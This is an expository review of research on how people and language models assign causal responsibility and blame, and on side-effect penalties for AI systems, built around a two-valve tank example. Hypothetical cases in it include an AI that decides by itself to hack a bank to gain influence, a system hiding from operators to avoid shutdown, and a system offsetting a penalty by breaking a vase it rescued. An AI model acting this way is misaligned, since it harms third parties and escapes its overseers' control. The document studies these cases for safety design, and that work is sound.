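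In a second experiment, 208 other people rated responsibility in 170 decisions. For the 24 decisions that both groups judged, the first group's ratings of surprise and importance predicted the second group's responsibility ratings with a correlation of 0.86. Importance had about three times the weight of surprise. Across all 170 decisions, pivotality and the number of supporters alone predicted the responsibility ratings with a correlation of 0.76, and adding surprise raised it only to 0.77.

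The fitted weights imply that a supporter's rating is about 20 points lower after a 5–0 vote than after a 3–2 vote, if three votes were needed and both votes were equally surprising. In Hu and colleagues' visible votes, the same change lowered ratings by the equivalent of 1.4 points. Hu and colleagues' diagrams drew attention to who could see whose vote. Langenhoff and colleagues varied the number of votes required across decisions, which may have made people think more about the count.

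The count also mattered less when the decision was a moral one. In a third experiment, one group judged committee members who had voted to change the font of government documents to Arial, and another judged members who had voted to bring back corporal punishment in schools. A third group rated how morally wrong it was to vote for corporal punishment. After exclusions, 236 participants remained.

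| Question | Average rating | Effect of pivotality |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the new font | 66.11 | 38.45 |
| Responsibility for corporal punishment | 78.42 | 8.90 |
| Wrongness of voting for corporal punishment | 88.60 | −0.10 |

The last column shows how many points a rating would rise if pivotality went from 0 to 1. The effect on ratings of responsibility for corporal punishment was too uncertain to rule out zero. Langenhoff and colleagues conclude that people care more about character when a decision is immoral, but they did not measure judgments of character in this experiment. Ratings were also higher in the moral case, which left less room for pivotality to raise them.

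### Helping and hindering

Surprise is an indirect measure of what someone wanted. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg asked about intentions directly in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments about social agents* (2022), which extends the counterfactual simulation model from colliding balls to people. Participants watched a red player try to reach a star within ten moves while a blue player moved boxes into or out of red's path. One group judged whether red would have succeeded without blue, another judged what blue intended, and a third judged whether red had succeeded or failed because of blue.

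In one clip, blue pushes a box into red's path, but another box already blocks the way to the star. Participants thought red would probably have failed anyway, yet they still gave blue a high causal rating, apparently because blue was clearly trying to hinder red. Across all the clips, simulations of what would have happened without blue correlated at 0.84 with the causal ratings, and adding intention raised the correlation to 0.96. Intention may therefore explain some of the credit and blame people assign when an outcome is overdetermined.

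Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg turned this idea into a model of responsibility in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making* (2026). The model infers blue's intention from the goal that would make blue's moves sensible. It estimates the difference blue made by simulating red's attempt many times without blue. It then takes a weighted sum of intention and difference. In the simplest scenes, this sum correlated with responsibility ratings at 0.93, compared with 0.90 for intention alone and 0.68 for the difference blue made.

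In a second experiment, blue could mislead red, for example by picking up a box as if to help and then leaving it in the way. The combination again predicted average ratings best (0.92), but it was the best model for only 14 of the 50 participants. For the others, either intention alone or the difference blue made was a better fit. In the experiment with up to twelve balls, a single consideration also fitted most participants best.

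People also hold someone responsible for failing to learn from experience. In a third experiment, participants rated how responsible red was for failing to reach the star. The average rating was 72.7 among those who had seen blue behave the same way in an earlier round, and 44.0 among those who had not. The model explains this by simulating what red would have done with more accurate beliefs about blue.

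### Trying harder

Effort was a poor substitute for intention in these scenes, because blue could work just as hard to hinder red as to help. But when contributors share a goal, effort matters a lot. *Actual and counterfactual effort contribute to responsibility attributions in collaborative tasks* (Xiang, Landy and colleagues, 2023) uses a fictional game show in which two contestants try to lift a box together. Each contestant has a strength from 1 to 10, and their effort is the percentage of that strength they use. A contestant's force is strength multiplied by effort, and the box rises if the two forces add up to at least its weight.

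Their model averages two considerations: how hard a contestant actually tried and whether a different level of effort would have changed the result. People blame contestants more for trying less hard and credit them more for trying harder. After a failure, the model takes each contestant separately and calculates the share of higher effort levels, in steps of one percentage point, at which the box would have risen. A contestant gets more blame if they could easily have changed the result and less if their partner could have.

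Suppose two contestants each have a strength of 5 and fail to lift a box that weighs 5. Ann uses 20 percent of her strength and Ben uses 60 percent, so their combined force is 1 + 3 = 4. Ann would have saved the lift with an effort of at least 40 percent, which covers 61 of the 80 higher levels, or about 0.76. Ben would have needed at least 80 percent, which covers 21 of his 40 higher levels, or about 0.53. On a scale from 0 to 1, their blame is:

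Ann: ½ × (1 − 0.20) + ½ × [0.76 + (1 − 0.53)] / 2 ≈ 0.71

Ben: ½ × (1 − 0.60) + ½ × [0.53 + (1 − 0.76)] / 2 ≈ 0.39

Either person could have saved the lift with full effort, so a but-for test that uses full effort as the alternative does not distinguish between them. The model assigns Ann more blame because she tried less and had more ways to succeed.

In four experiments with 717 participants, this combination predicted people's judgments better than models based only on what contestants did or only on what they could have done. *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) reports that the combination's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.92 for failures and 0.90 for successes. It also found that language models rely mostly on force. When two contestants tried equally hard, people gave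 them similar credit or blame even if one was much stronger. When they produced equal force, people gave more credit to the weaker one, who had tried harder, and blamed the stronger one more for a failure.

People use a simpler rule when they hand out money. In *People reward others based on their willingness to exert effort*, Xiang, Landy and colleagues asked participants to give contestants bonuses instead of rating their responsibility. Actual effort alone best predicted the bonuses. A person may therefore think two contributors differ in responsibility but still want to reward them equally.

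### Paying to punish and reward

In *Blame and Praise* (Anselm, Bhatia and colleagues, 2022), participants' decisions affected how much real money they and others received. Five voters chose in turn between two ways of dividing 50 points between themselves and five recipients, and the majority decided. In one version, the fair option gave everyone 5 points, and the unfair option gave each voter 9 and each recipient 1. One recipient, chosen at random, could then give up an extra point to punish or reward individual voters with up to seven points. Recipients decided in advance what they would do after every possible sequence of votes. Thirty recipients could only punish, 30 could only reward and 30 could do both.

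The third vote for an option settled the result, and recipients who could only punish or only reward treated it differently from the first two:

| Voter for the winning option | Average punishment, unfair outcome | Average reward, fair outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.18 | 0.94 |
| Second | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Third | 1.52 | 1.19 |

The degree of responsibility gives all three voters the same value because it ignores voting order. But recipients seem to have considered what each voter could still affect at the time. They also punished or rewarded the fourth and fifth supporters less, since the result was already settled. Athletes who knew that their team's result was settled similarly received lower ratings. Being first to support an option made no reliable difference.

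How someone voted affected how much recipients punished them more than whether the vote settled the result. In an analysis of all the motives together, voting for the unfair option added about 0.80 points of punishment, and casting the deciding third vote added another 0.60. The third vote made no reliable difference when recipients could both punish and reward. Voters seem to have partly anticipated how recipients would react, and sometimes left an unfair decision to others to avoid the blame.

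These averages combine people who behaved very differently. Half the recipients who could only punish did so little or not at all, perhaps because they held nobody responsible or preferred to keep their point. Another group punished mainly the voters who could still affect the result, especially the third voter. Others punished anyone who had voted for the unfair option, and two people concentrated on the first voter to support it. Rewards showed the same main patterns, and about half the recipients again gave little. The same person did not always treat pivotality consistently. Among 29 recipients who could both punish and reward, 14 followed one pattern for punishment and another for reward.

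## Judgments about AI systems and by them

Suppose an AI system operates Ann's valve. It opens the valve, Ben opens his, and the tank overflows. The equation is the same as before, so a model that uses only the equation gives the AI system the same score it gave Ann. People might judge the AI system differently from Ann, for example because they doubt that it was free to act otherwise. Judgments by AI systems matter too, because some people now use language models to help evaluate their colleagues, and those models may not assign credit and blame as people do.

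### Who chose the harmful means

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with participants from the United Kingdom and the United States. In the basic story, a user asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly." The system decides by itself to hack a bank, which costs the bank and its clients millions. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much the user and the system each caused the losses, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen the outcome. They also judged how likely the losses would have been without the user and how likely without the system.

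The 50 participants in the first experiment gave the AI system an average causal rating of 80.4 and the user 42.2. The average blame ratings were 78.4 for the system and 45 for the user. Participants put the likelihood of the losses at 16.1 without the system and 38.3 without the user. The system acted last and broke the law, while the user made a harmless request, so the system's higher ratings might have little to do with it being an AI. Participants' own explanations most often mentioned intent or foreseeability (26 percent), autonomy (20 percent) and broken norms (18 percent).

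The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI system decided. When the user explicitly told it to hack the bank, the order of the causal ratings reversed, with an average of 82 for the user and 62.2 for the system. In another version, the system also chose the goal, because it had concluded that money would increase its influence. The system's rating was 78.1 and the user's was 48. These ratings did not differ significantly from those in the basic story, where the system chose only the means.

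In an earlier experiment by Cheung and colleagues, one person told another to do something harmful, and participants usually rated the person who did it as more of a cause than the person who gave the order. Carro and Lagnado contrast this with their own result for the explicit order and suggest that people see an AI system as less able than a person to refuse. In their third experiment, 160 people read stories in which the AI system gave the instruction and the human hacked the bank. The table compares these participants' causal ratings with those from the second experiment.

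| Story | Human | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hack, AI system carries it out | 82.03 | 62.20 |
| AI system orders the hack, human carries it out | 84.42 | 56.34 |
| Human asks for money, AI system chooses to hack | 50.91 | 79.50 |
| AI system asks for money, human chooses to hack | 92.70 | 27.36 |

When either the human or the AI system ordered the hack and the other carried it out, the human got the higher rating in both roles. When the instruction was harmless, whoever chose to hack got the higher rating, but a human who made that choice still scored 13 points more than an AI system that did the same. The swapped stories are less realistic, though, because the AI system wanted the money for its own political campaign, which some readers may have found hard to take seriously.

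### Adding a developer

The fourth experiment, with 159 people, added the company that developed the AI system. In the basic story, the developer had not tested the system's security properly. Participants gave the developer an average causal rating of 81.76, the system 73.28 and the user 38.10. In the version where the user ordered the hack, the developer knew the system could help attack banks but released it anyway. The user's average was 85.70, the developer's 77.89 and the system's 54.27.

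Carro and Lagnado compare these ratings with those from the second experiment, which had no developer. In the basic story, adding the developer lowered the user's rating from 50.91 to 38.10. The AI system's rating fell from 79.50 to 73.28, but this change was not significant. They conclude that adding a human to the story affects how people judge the other humans in it, but not how they judge the AI system. The drop for the user resembles supersession, since the developer's negligence made the user's harmless request seem less like a cause.

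The evidence for this contrast is weak, because the user's rating did not fall significantly more than the system's. The stories also differed in that the user in the second experiment said he wanted the money for a political campaign, while the fourth experiment left this out. The first experiment left it out too, and its participants rated the user at 42.2, close to 38.10, with no developer in the story. But the fourth experiment added that the user had left the system unsupervised, which should have raised his rating.

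The same experiment gave a clearer result on the but-for test. When the user ordered the hack, participants rated the likelihood of the losses without the user at 58.79 if the story included the developer and at about 24 if it did not. Those who read about the developer may have thought that someone else would have made the same request. The counterfactual replacement model would predict that they rated the user as less of a cause, but they did not.

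In the fifth experiment, 160 people read that the AI system consisted of a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. In the basic story, participants rated the tool 78.36, the language model 68.69 and the user only 25.04. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants spread responsibility over more components, leaving less for the user. But the tool alone received almost as much as the whole system did in the second experiment, which should not have happened if participants were dividing a fixed amount. The longer description of what the machine did may instead have made the user's request seem more remote.

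### A human and an AI system side by side

In all these stories, a causal chain produced the harm. The user's request led to the hack, and even the developer contributed only through the AI system. Ann's and Ben's valves instead feed the tank separately, so the experiments don't directly test overdetermination.

Cars with shared control are a closer match. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* describes a study that asked almost 5,000 people who was to blame for an accident when a human driver and an intelligent car had both made mistakes. Respondents blamed the human more. If the human and the car could each have corrected the other's mistake, the accident required both mistakes, just as an overflow with the wide drain requires both valves. The human and the car would then be equally pivotal, and the but-for test could not explain why respondents blamed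 the human more.

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found no such difference between humans and machines. Across three studies, 628 people read about a human and an autonomous machine that each contributed to a harmful outcome, in settings such as driving, medicine and military operations. Participants blamed whichever had violated a norm, and the effect was no stronger for humans than for machines. In the third study, the more participants blamed one, the less they blamed the other. Meier and colleagues conclude that people hold machines they see as autonomous to human standards. People may see a car that shares control with a driver more as an assistant, which could explain the different result.

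Perceived autonomy also seems to matter when it is unclear who made a mistake. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies with 1,801 participants. In a typical story, two team members process bank loans together, and the team wrongly discriminates against some of the applicants. The story does not reveal which member was at fault. Participants held a human employee more responsible if the teammate was an AI system than if it was another human:

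| Who the participant judged | Teammate was an AI system | Teammate was human |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves, in the employee's place (first study) | 47.81 | 40.81 |
| Another person, serious harm (second study) | 65.59 | 51.42 |
| Another person, minor harm (second study) | 64.96 | 53.83 |

The third and fourth studies found differences of 9 to 10 points. People accepted more responsibility themselves when they could have blamed a machine. In the second study, the AI system's lower perceived autonomy helped explain the effect. Later studies found no evidence that the effect came from doubts about whether the system had a mind, or from a threat to participants' self-worth. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the studies. Their stories also allow another interpretation. Someone who thinks an AI system only follows instructions may infer that the human made the bad decision. That person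 would be assuming different facts rather than applying a stricter standard to humans.

None of these experiments compares a case where a human and an AI system were both needed with one where either alone was enough. The findings suggest that, with the wide drain, people would blame Ben more than the AI system unless they thought the system had decided for itself to open its valve. They give little basis for predicting judgments about the narrow drain. It is also unknown whether abnormal deflation, the lower causal rating for a rule-breaker whose contribution was not needed, applies to a machine.

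### Taking turns at the wheel

An earlier experiment used a simulation instead of stories, which made it possible to calculate what would have happened otherwise. In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration* (Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, 2024), a human and an AI system shared the driving on a trip to work across a grid of eight by eight squares. The human knew which roads were closed, and the AI system knew where traffic was congested. Neither knew about an accident until the car was close to it. At some point, the AI system offered to switch drivers or asked to keep driving, and the human decided who would drive the rest of the way.

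Their model bases the human's responsibility for arriving late on that decision:

human responsibility = α₁ + α₂ × expectancy + α₃ × success + α₄ × expectancy × success

Expectancy is the probability that the human would have made the opposite decision, given what they knew. Success is the probability that the car would then have arrived on time. Someone who keeps driving when the AI system looked like the better choice, and would in fact have arrived on time, is therefore more responsible. For the AI system, the formula is:

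AI responsibility = β₁ + β₂ × success without the AI + β₃ × (maximum rating − human responsibility)

The middle term counts only if the AI system drove part of the way. The last term reflects the assumption that people hold the AI system more responsible when they hold the human less responsible. Tsirtsis and colleagues estimated the constants α and β from participants' ratings.

Fifty participants watched 16 trips that all ended too late. The trips formed eight pairs, much like the clips of colliding balls with and without a brick. Both trips in a pair showed the same drive, but because of a small difference in the map, the opposite decision would have succeeded in only one of them. Participants rated the human 6.48 points more responsible on average in that trip, but the 95 percent interval ran from −0.75 to 13.78, so there may have been no effect. They also held the human more responsible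 when the decision was bad given what the human knew. The AI system's average rating did not depend on whether the decision was bad in this sense, and it was lower than the human's overall.

| What predicts the ratings | Correlation for the human | Correlation for the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Time spent driving | 0.38 | 0.96 |

Participants seem to have judged the human partly by what a different decision would have achieved, and the AI system by how much it drove, though their ratings of the AI system varied little from trip to trip. The averages also hide differences between people. Time spent driving best predicted the human's responsibility for 21 of the 50 participants, while the full model was best for only three. The formula for the AI system may have done worse partly because of its last term, since people in other experiments did not divide a fixed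 amount of responsibility.

Tsirtsis and colleagues suggested studying whether people weigh actual and possible contributions differently for humans and AI systems. The later experiments on human-AI teams used written stories and did not measure those weights. Other researchers, including Gerstenberg, examined the same two considerations in language models' judgments.

### How language models judge causes

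*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a set of difficult tests for language models, includes causal questions that a model has to answer as most people would. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 45 percent of them correctly. It missed 44 of the 45 questions whose correct answer was "ambiguous," 24 of the 49 whose answer was "no," and only 10 of the 48 whose answer was "yes," so it called things causes more readily than people do. Some of its mistakes were in cases where one person broke a rule and another followed it, and people name only the rule-breaker as a cause.

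*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) asked language models and people for probabilities in situations where one effect had two possible causes. Most of the models *explained away* much more strongly than people did, meaning that knowing one cause was present lowered their probability for the other by more. For example, if the floor is wet, learning that Ben's valve was open leaves less reason to think that the other valve was open too. Attribution starts once the facts are known, so this result does not show how the models would divide responsibility between two open valves. But a language model working out what happened might rule out a second contributor more readily than a person would.

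### Credit for force and credit for effort

Xiang and colleagues compared responsibility judgments in more detail, using the game in which two contestants lift a box. They gave GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 written descriptions of 55 attempts and asked how much credit or blame each contestant deserved, from 0 to 10. They compared the answers with people's ratings and with several models of how people might judge. One of these, the force model, is based only on how much force a contestant produced.

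Suppose Ann has a strength of 8 and uses half of it, while Ben has a strength of 4 and uses all of it. Each produces a force of 4, so together they fail to lift a box that weighs 10. The force model gives each of them a blame score of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model that best fits people's ratings also includes actual and possible effort. It gives Ann about 0.63 and Ben 0.12, because they could have lifted the box if Ann had used all her strength, as Ben already did.

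In cases like this, the three language models, unlike people, blamed both contestants to a similar degree. When two contestants tried equally hard, the language models blamed the weaker one more for a failure. The table shows how closely the language models' answers followed the force model and people's ratings.

| Language model | Force model, failures | Force model, successes | People, failures | People, successes |
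|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.35 | 0.80 | −0.11 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.90 |

For successes, all three language models' answers correlated more strongly with people's ratings than with the force model's predictions, so the language models differ from people mostly in how they assign blame.

*Actual or counterfactual?* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same team, supports this. It tested ten language models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters), Llama 3.3 (70 billion) and Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion). The force model was the best fit for seven of them, including all four Llama models. None of the proposed explanations fitted GPT-3.5 or the smaller Qwen model, and two fitted the larger Qwen model equally well. Larger models within a family generally came closer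 to people's judgments of failures, but force usually remained the better explanation of the models' answers.

All ten are older models, so the results may not apply to current ones. Requiring the models to reply with a single number may also have affected the results. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked language models and people three questions about a patient's responsibility in a healthcare story. Models that reasoned before answering did not differ significantly from people on any question, while the other models gave lower ratings than people on two. The story involved only one person, so the study does not show whether reasoning would help a model compare two contributors.

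### Looking inside the models

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 language models, including models from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok families, on 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame. In one story, a general orders an artillery strike and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The platoon leader and a soldier know that workers are cleaning one of them, but the general does not. The platoon leader chooses that building, and the strike injures the workers. The model rates each person's responsibility and blame as none, low, medium or high.

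Grok-4.3 matched the human answers most often, but only 58 percent of the time. It did somewhat better at ranking the people in a story, with an average correlation of 0.627. The human answers came from two psychology experts, who agreed on 86.8 percent of the questions before Yu and colleagues removed the rest. Among the 23 open-source models, larger ones agreed with the experts more often. The gap between the best model and the experts was still large, but two experts may not represent how the public would judge.

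Yu and colleagues also examined the internal states of five small models: Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to predict five facts about a person in a story: whether the person acted intentionally, acted freely, could have foreseen the outcome, could have prevented it, and had a duty to prevent it. For intention and duty, the probes' accuracy approached 90 percent in the three larger models, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

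A probe can find information that a model doesn't use, so Yu and colleagues also altered the models' internal activity to strengthen or weaken each piece of information. Strengthening the signal for intention or duty tended to make the models assign more responsibility and blame, and weakening it had the opposite effect. Both signals had these effects in all five models at some middle and later stages of processing, and random changes of the same size did not explain them.

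The signal for whether the person could have prevented the outcome had the fewest reliable effects. Of the five facts, this one is closest to what a contributor could have done differently, which GPT-4o and GPT-4 also gave too little weight when they assigned blame in the box-lifting game. But the probes tested other models on other stories, and they did not vary whether one contribution was enough or several were needed.

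## What impact measures charge an AI for in shared outcomes

People and language models judge an AI system's part in an overflow after it happens. An impact measure discourages the overflow beforehand by subtracting a penalty from the reward that the system learns to maximize. If Ben's valve was also open, the size of the penalty depends on what the designer compares the overflow with.

### A reward minus a penalty

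Designers can rarely list everything an AI system should leave alone. If a robot earns a reward for crossing a room quickly and a vase stands on the shortest path, the robot will knock it over, because nothing in its reward concerns vases. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a general penalty for disturbing the surroundings. At every time step, the system receives

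task reward − β × d(actual state; baseline state)

The baseline state is the designer's standard of comparison, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Some tasks require permanent changes, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette, so β should be low enough that the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for the eggs. It should also be high enough that saving a few seconds on the way across the room does not outweigh the penalty for breaking the vase.

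The simplest baseline is the system's starting state, but it can give the system a reason to prevent or undo changes that other people make. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the system has a reason to take the dish off the belt first. At the tank, the same baseline would give an AI system a reason to shut Ben's valve, even if Ben had permission to open it.

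The inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the system had done nothing. The customer would still have eaten the sushi, so the system incurs no penalty for letting it happen. But this baseline can lead to *offsetting*. Suppose a system earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt. In the baseline the vase is broken, so the penalty continues for as long as the vase stays whole. To avoid this penalty, the system can collect its reward, then put the vase back on the belt and let it break.

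*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) avoids this with a *stepwise* inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, given everything the system has already done. The system is penalized once for rescuing the vase, and breaking it afterwards does not cancel that penalty.

### Measuring the deviation

Krakovna and colleagues measure deviation by what the system can still bring about. The reachability R(x; y) is 1 if the system can certainly get from state x to state y and 0 if it can't. With discounting, it is lower the longer the journey takes. *Relative reachability* is the average loss of reachability over all states s:

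d = (1/number of states) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s), 0)

An older measure depended only on whether the system could return to the baseline, so it gave the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. The average instead rises with each state that becomes unreachable.

In Turner and colleagues' *attainable utility preservation*, a set of extra reward functions takes the place of the states. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward of kind i that the system can expect if it takes action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

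penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

total reward = task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The division makes the penalty independent of the units of the extra rewards, and λ serves the same purpose as β. The extra reward functions don't have to describe anything people care about. In simulations, as few as five randomly generated ones were enough to discourage side effects, apparently because an accident that ruins one goal tends to ruin many others.

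The two measures also treat gains differently. Relative reachability penalizes only losses, while attainable utility preservation penalizes any change. Turner and colleagues chose to penalize gains because a system might otherwise avoid shutdown. If operators would switch off a system that does nothing, hiding from them increases the rewards it can still obtain, and a measure that counts only losses would not penalize it for hiding.

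Suppose the tank example has only two states, a dry floor and a wet floor that nobody can dry. The system can reach both states from the dry one but only the wet state from the wet one, so an avoidable overflow has a relative reachability penalty of ½ × [(1 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = ½. With a single extra reward function that equals 1 while the floor is dry and 0 once it is wet, the attainable utility penalty before scaling is |0 − 1| = 1. Since β and λ can rescale either penalty, we can count an overflow as 1 under both measures.

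Recent successors mostly change how the penalty is calculated and weighted. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation but accepts any scoring function in place of the Q-values and replaces the fixed λ with a weight that adjusts while the system runs. The adjustable weight gives a formal guarantee on how often violations occur. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise inaction baseline, penalizes only changes for the worse, and adds a model of other agents. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), work on side effects still often uses inaction as the baseline.

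### The charge for the overflow

Suppose again that an AI system operates Ann's valve, and that both valves are open. If the drain is wide, Ben's water alone would have drained away. The floor is wet in the actual state but dry in the baseline, where the system does nothing, so the charge is 1. If the drain is narrow, Ben's water alone would have flooded the floor. The floor is wet in both states, so the charge is 0.

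In the preempted flood, Ben keeps his valve shut only because he sees the AI system's water, so the charge depends on whether the baseline predicts what he would have done otherwise. If it predicts that he would have opened the valve, the charge is 0. If it leaves the valve shut, as it actually was, the charge is 1. Turner and colleagues intend the stepwise baseline to allow for other agents' responses, which favors using the prediction, for a charge of 0.

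In all three cases, the penalty equals the size of the outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without the system (the but-for test), and zero otherwise. Krakovna and colleagues justify the inaction baseline by pointing out that changes the system did not cause would also occur without it, and so carry no penalty. But the system may also have caused a change that would have occurred without it, as in the narrow-drain flood.

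The charge also depends on what "doing nothing" means. Krakovna and colleagues treat it as having the same effect as switching the system off for that time step. They mention an earlier definition, by Armstrong and Levinstein, in which nobody ever turns the system on. If the plant had never used the AI system, Ann would presumably still have her job. If she had opened the valve as usual, the tank would have overflowed with either drain. The charge would then be 0, even when the overflow needed both valves.

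A stepwise baseline can miss an outcome that occurs after the system's action. Suppose the drain is wide and Ben opens his valve some time after the AI system opens its own. Just after the system acts, the floor is dry, as it would have been if the system had done nothing. When Ben acts, the baseline already includes the system's open valve, so the floor floods in the baseline too. A measure that compares only present states therefore never charges the system for the flood.

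Krakovna and colleagues solve this by comparing two simulated futures, one that follows the action and one that follows inaction. The system does nothing further in either. A difference k steps ahead has a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ, where γ is slightly below 1. If the measure considers only whether the floor is dry, and Ben opens his valve m steps after the AI system, the charge works out at γᵐ with the wide drain and 1 − γᵐ with the narrow one. For γ = 0.99, this gives:

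| Steps before Ben opens his valve | Wide drain (AND) | Narrow drain (OR) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

With the narrow drain, the system is responsible for the floor getting wet sooner, and the charge grows with the number of dry steps lost. With the wide drain, a long delay reduces the charge because it makes the damage more distant. The charge for the preempted flood is the one in the narrow-drain column, with m as the time Ben would have taken to act.

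### What end states leave out

People who judged the colliding balls gave high causal ratings even in the overdetermination and preemption clips, where an impact measure with an inaction baseline would assign no penalty. They did so partly because of how-causation, which is whether a ball affected how the outcome came about. A comparison with the inaction baseline cannot measure this.

In the preempted flood, the AI system's water covers the floor in the actual state, and Ben's water covers it to the same depth in the baseline. The measure d takes only these two states as inputs. When they are the same, both relative reachability and attainable utility give 0, and no choice of β, λ or extra reward functions can make the penalty positive.

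A designer could describe the states in more detail. If two open valves spill twice as much water as one, a measure that includes the volume will penalize the AI system for the extra water in the narrow-drain flood. But this penalty is for making the flood worse, and it does not apply to the preempted flood, which has no extra water. The state could instead include a permanent record of which valve the water came from. The measure would then distinguish the two histories, but it might also penalize the system for every other lasting entry in the record, however harmless.

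Penalizing the action itself avoids the need to compare states. *RLVP* (2026) rewards a system for the outcome and penalizes it for violations along the way. Such a penalty could apply to opening a valve against orders, regardless of what Ben did. However, the designer would have to specify the violation, and impact measures were supposed to make listing violations unnecessary. In the paper's experiments, a system trained with a penalty but no reward for the outcome also learned to do nothing useful and failed the task in every run.

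### Dividing the overflow with the Shapley value

The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, divides an effect among its contributors. A contributor's Shapley value is the amount it adds when contributors join one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) describes several methods that use the Shapley value to turn an overall effect into individual responsibilities.

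Two contributors can join in only two orders. With the wide drain, one open valve does not flood the floor, so the AI system adds nothing if it joins first and 1 if it joins second. With the narrow drain, one open valve is enough, so the AI system adds 1 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second. Averaged over the two orders, its value is ½ with either drain, and so is Ben's.

In the preempted flood, the AI system's value depends on what counts as Ben's contribution. If only open valves count, Ben adds nothing in either order and the system's value is 1. If Ben's contribution is his plan to open his valve whenever the system doesn't, that plan would flood the floor by itself, so each of them gets ½.

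Some methods for assigning responsibility for a bad outcome split it evenly between two causes. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026) uses the Shapley value to divide a financial agent's losses among faulty messages, and gives equal shares to two faults that were each sufficient to cause the loss. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, assign half to each exposure, whether a disease requires both or either one is enough. If the disease would have occurred with neither exposure, both get 0.

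They apply the rule to a worker who smoked, was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer. Nobody can tell how the exposures combined in this particular worker, but earlier research estimated the risk of lung cancer at 0.12 percent with neither exposure, 0.95 percent with smoking alone, 0.67 percent with asbestos alone and 4.51 percent with both. If neither exposure ever prevents cancer and nothing else distorts the comparison, smoking's average share is

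(4.51 + 0.95 − 0.67 − 0.12) / (2 × 4.51) ≈ 51.8 percent

Asbestos gets 45.6 percent, and the remaining 2.7 percent is background risk. The formula divides the Shapley value of the four risks by the risk with both exposures. On the same assumptions, the but-for test gives a chance of (4.51 − 0.67) / 4.51, or about 85 percent, that the worker would have stayed healthy without smoking, and about 79 percent without asbestos. These add up to 164 percent because many such cancers needed both exposures.

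An average over hypothetical groups can describe a single event poorly. *FunnelAudit* (2026) compared Shapley-type scores with the degree of responsibility for incidents in recommender systems. In 96 to 100 percent of incidents where a system had included an item, the component with the highest score was one of those responsible. But *FunnelAudit* concludes that the scores cannot replace the degree of responsibility, because they also average over imagined situations in which the incident never happened. According to *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), the Shapley value can also assign more blame to agents who contribute more to a task, which may conflict with people's intuitions about teamwork.

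### The charges side by side

The table gives the AI system's score on each measure when an overflow counts as 1. Scores on the two selection models also depend on how often each valve is open, so these models have separate rows for a valve the system rarely opens and one it usually opens.

| Measure | Wide drain (AND) | Narrow drain (OR) | Preempted flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 if Ben would have acted, 1 if his valve stays shut |
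| Degree of responsibility | 1 | ½ | 1 or ½, depending on the permitted changes |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | ½ if Ben's plan counts, 1 if only open valves count |
| Necessity-sufficiency, AI opens on 10% of days and Ben on 90% | 0.99 | 0.10 | – |
| Necessity-sufficiency, AI opens on 90% of days and Ben on 10% | 0.19 | 0.90 | – |
| Effect size, AI opens on 10% of days and Ben on 90% | 0.94 | 0.10 | – |
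| Effect size, AI opens on 90% of days and Ben on 10% | 0.10 | 0.94 | – |

The last column is blank for the selection models because they only rank contributions already identified as causes.

The selection models give an answer close to the inaction baseline's when the AI system rarely opens the valve, and nearly the opposite answer when it usually does. The inaction baseline, the degree of responsibility and the Shapley value do not depend on these frequencies, except where a designer needs them to predict what Ben would have done.

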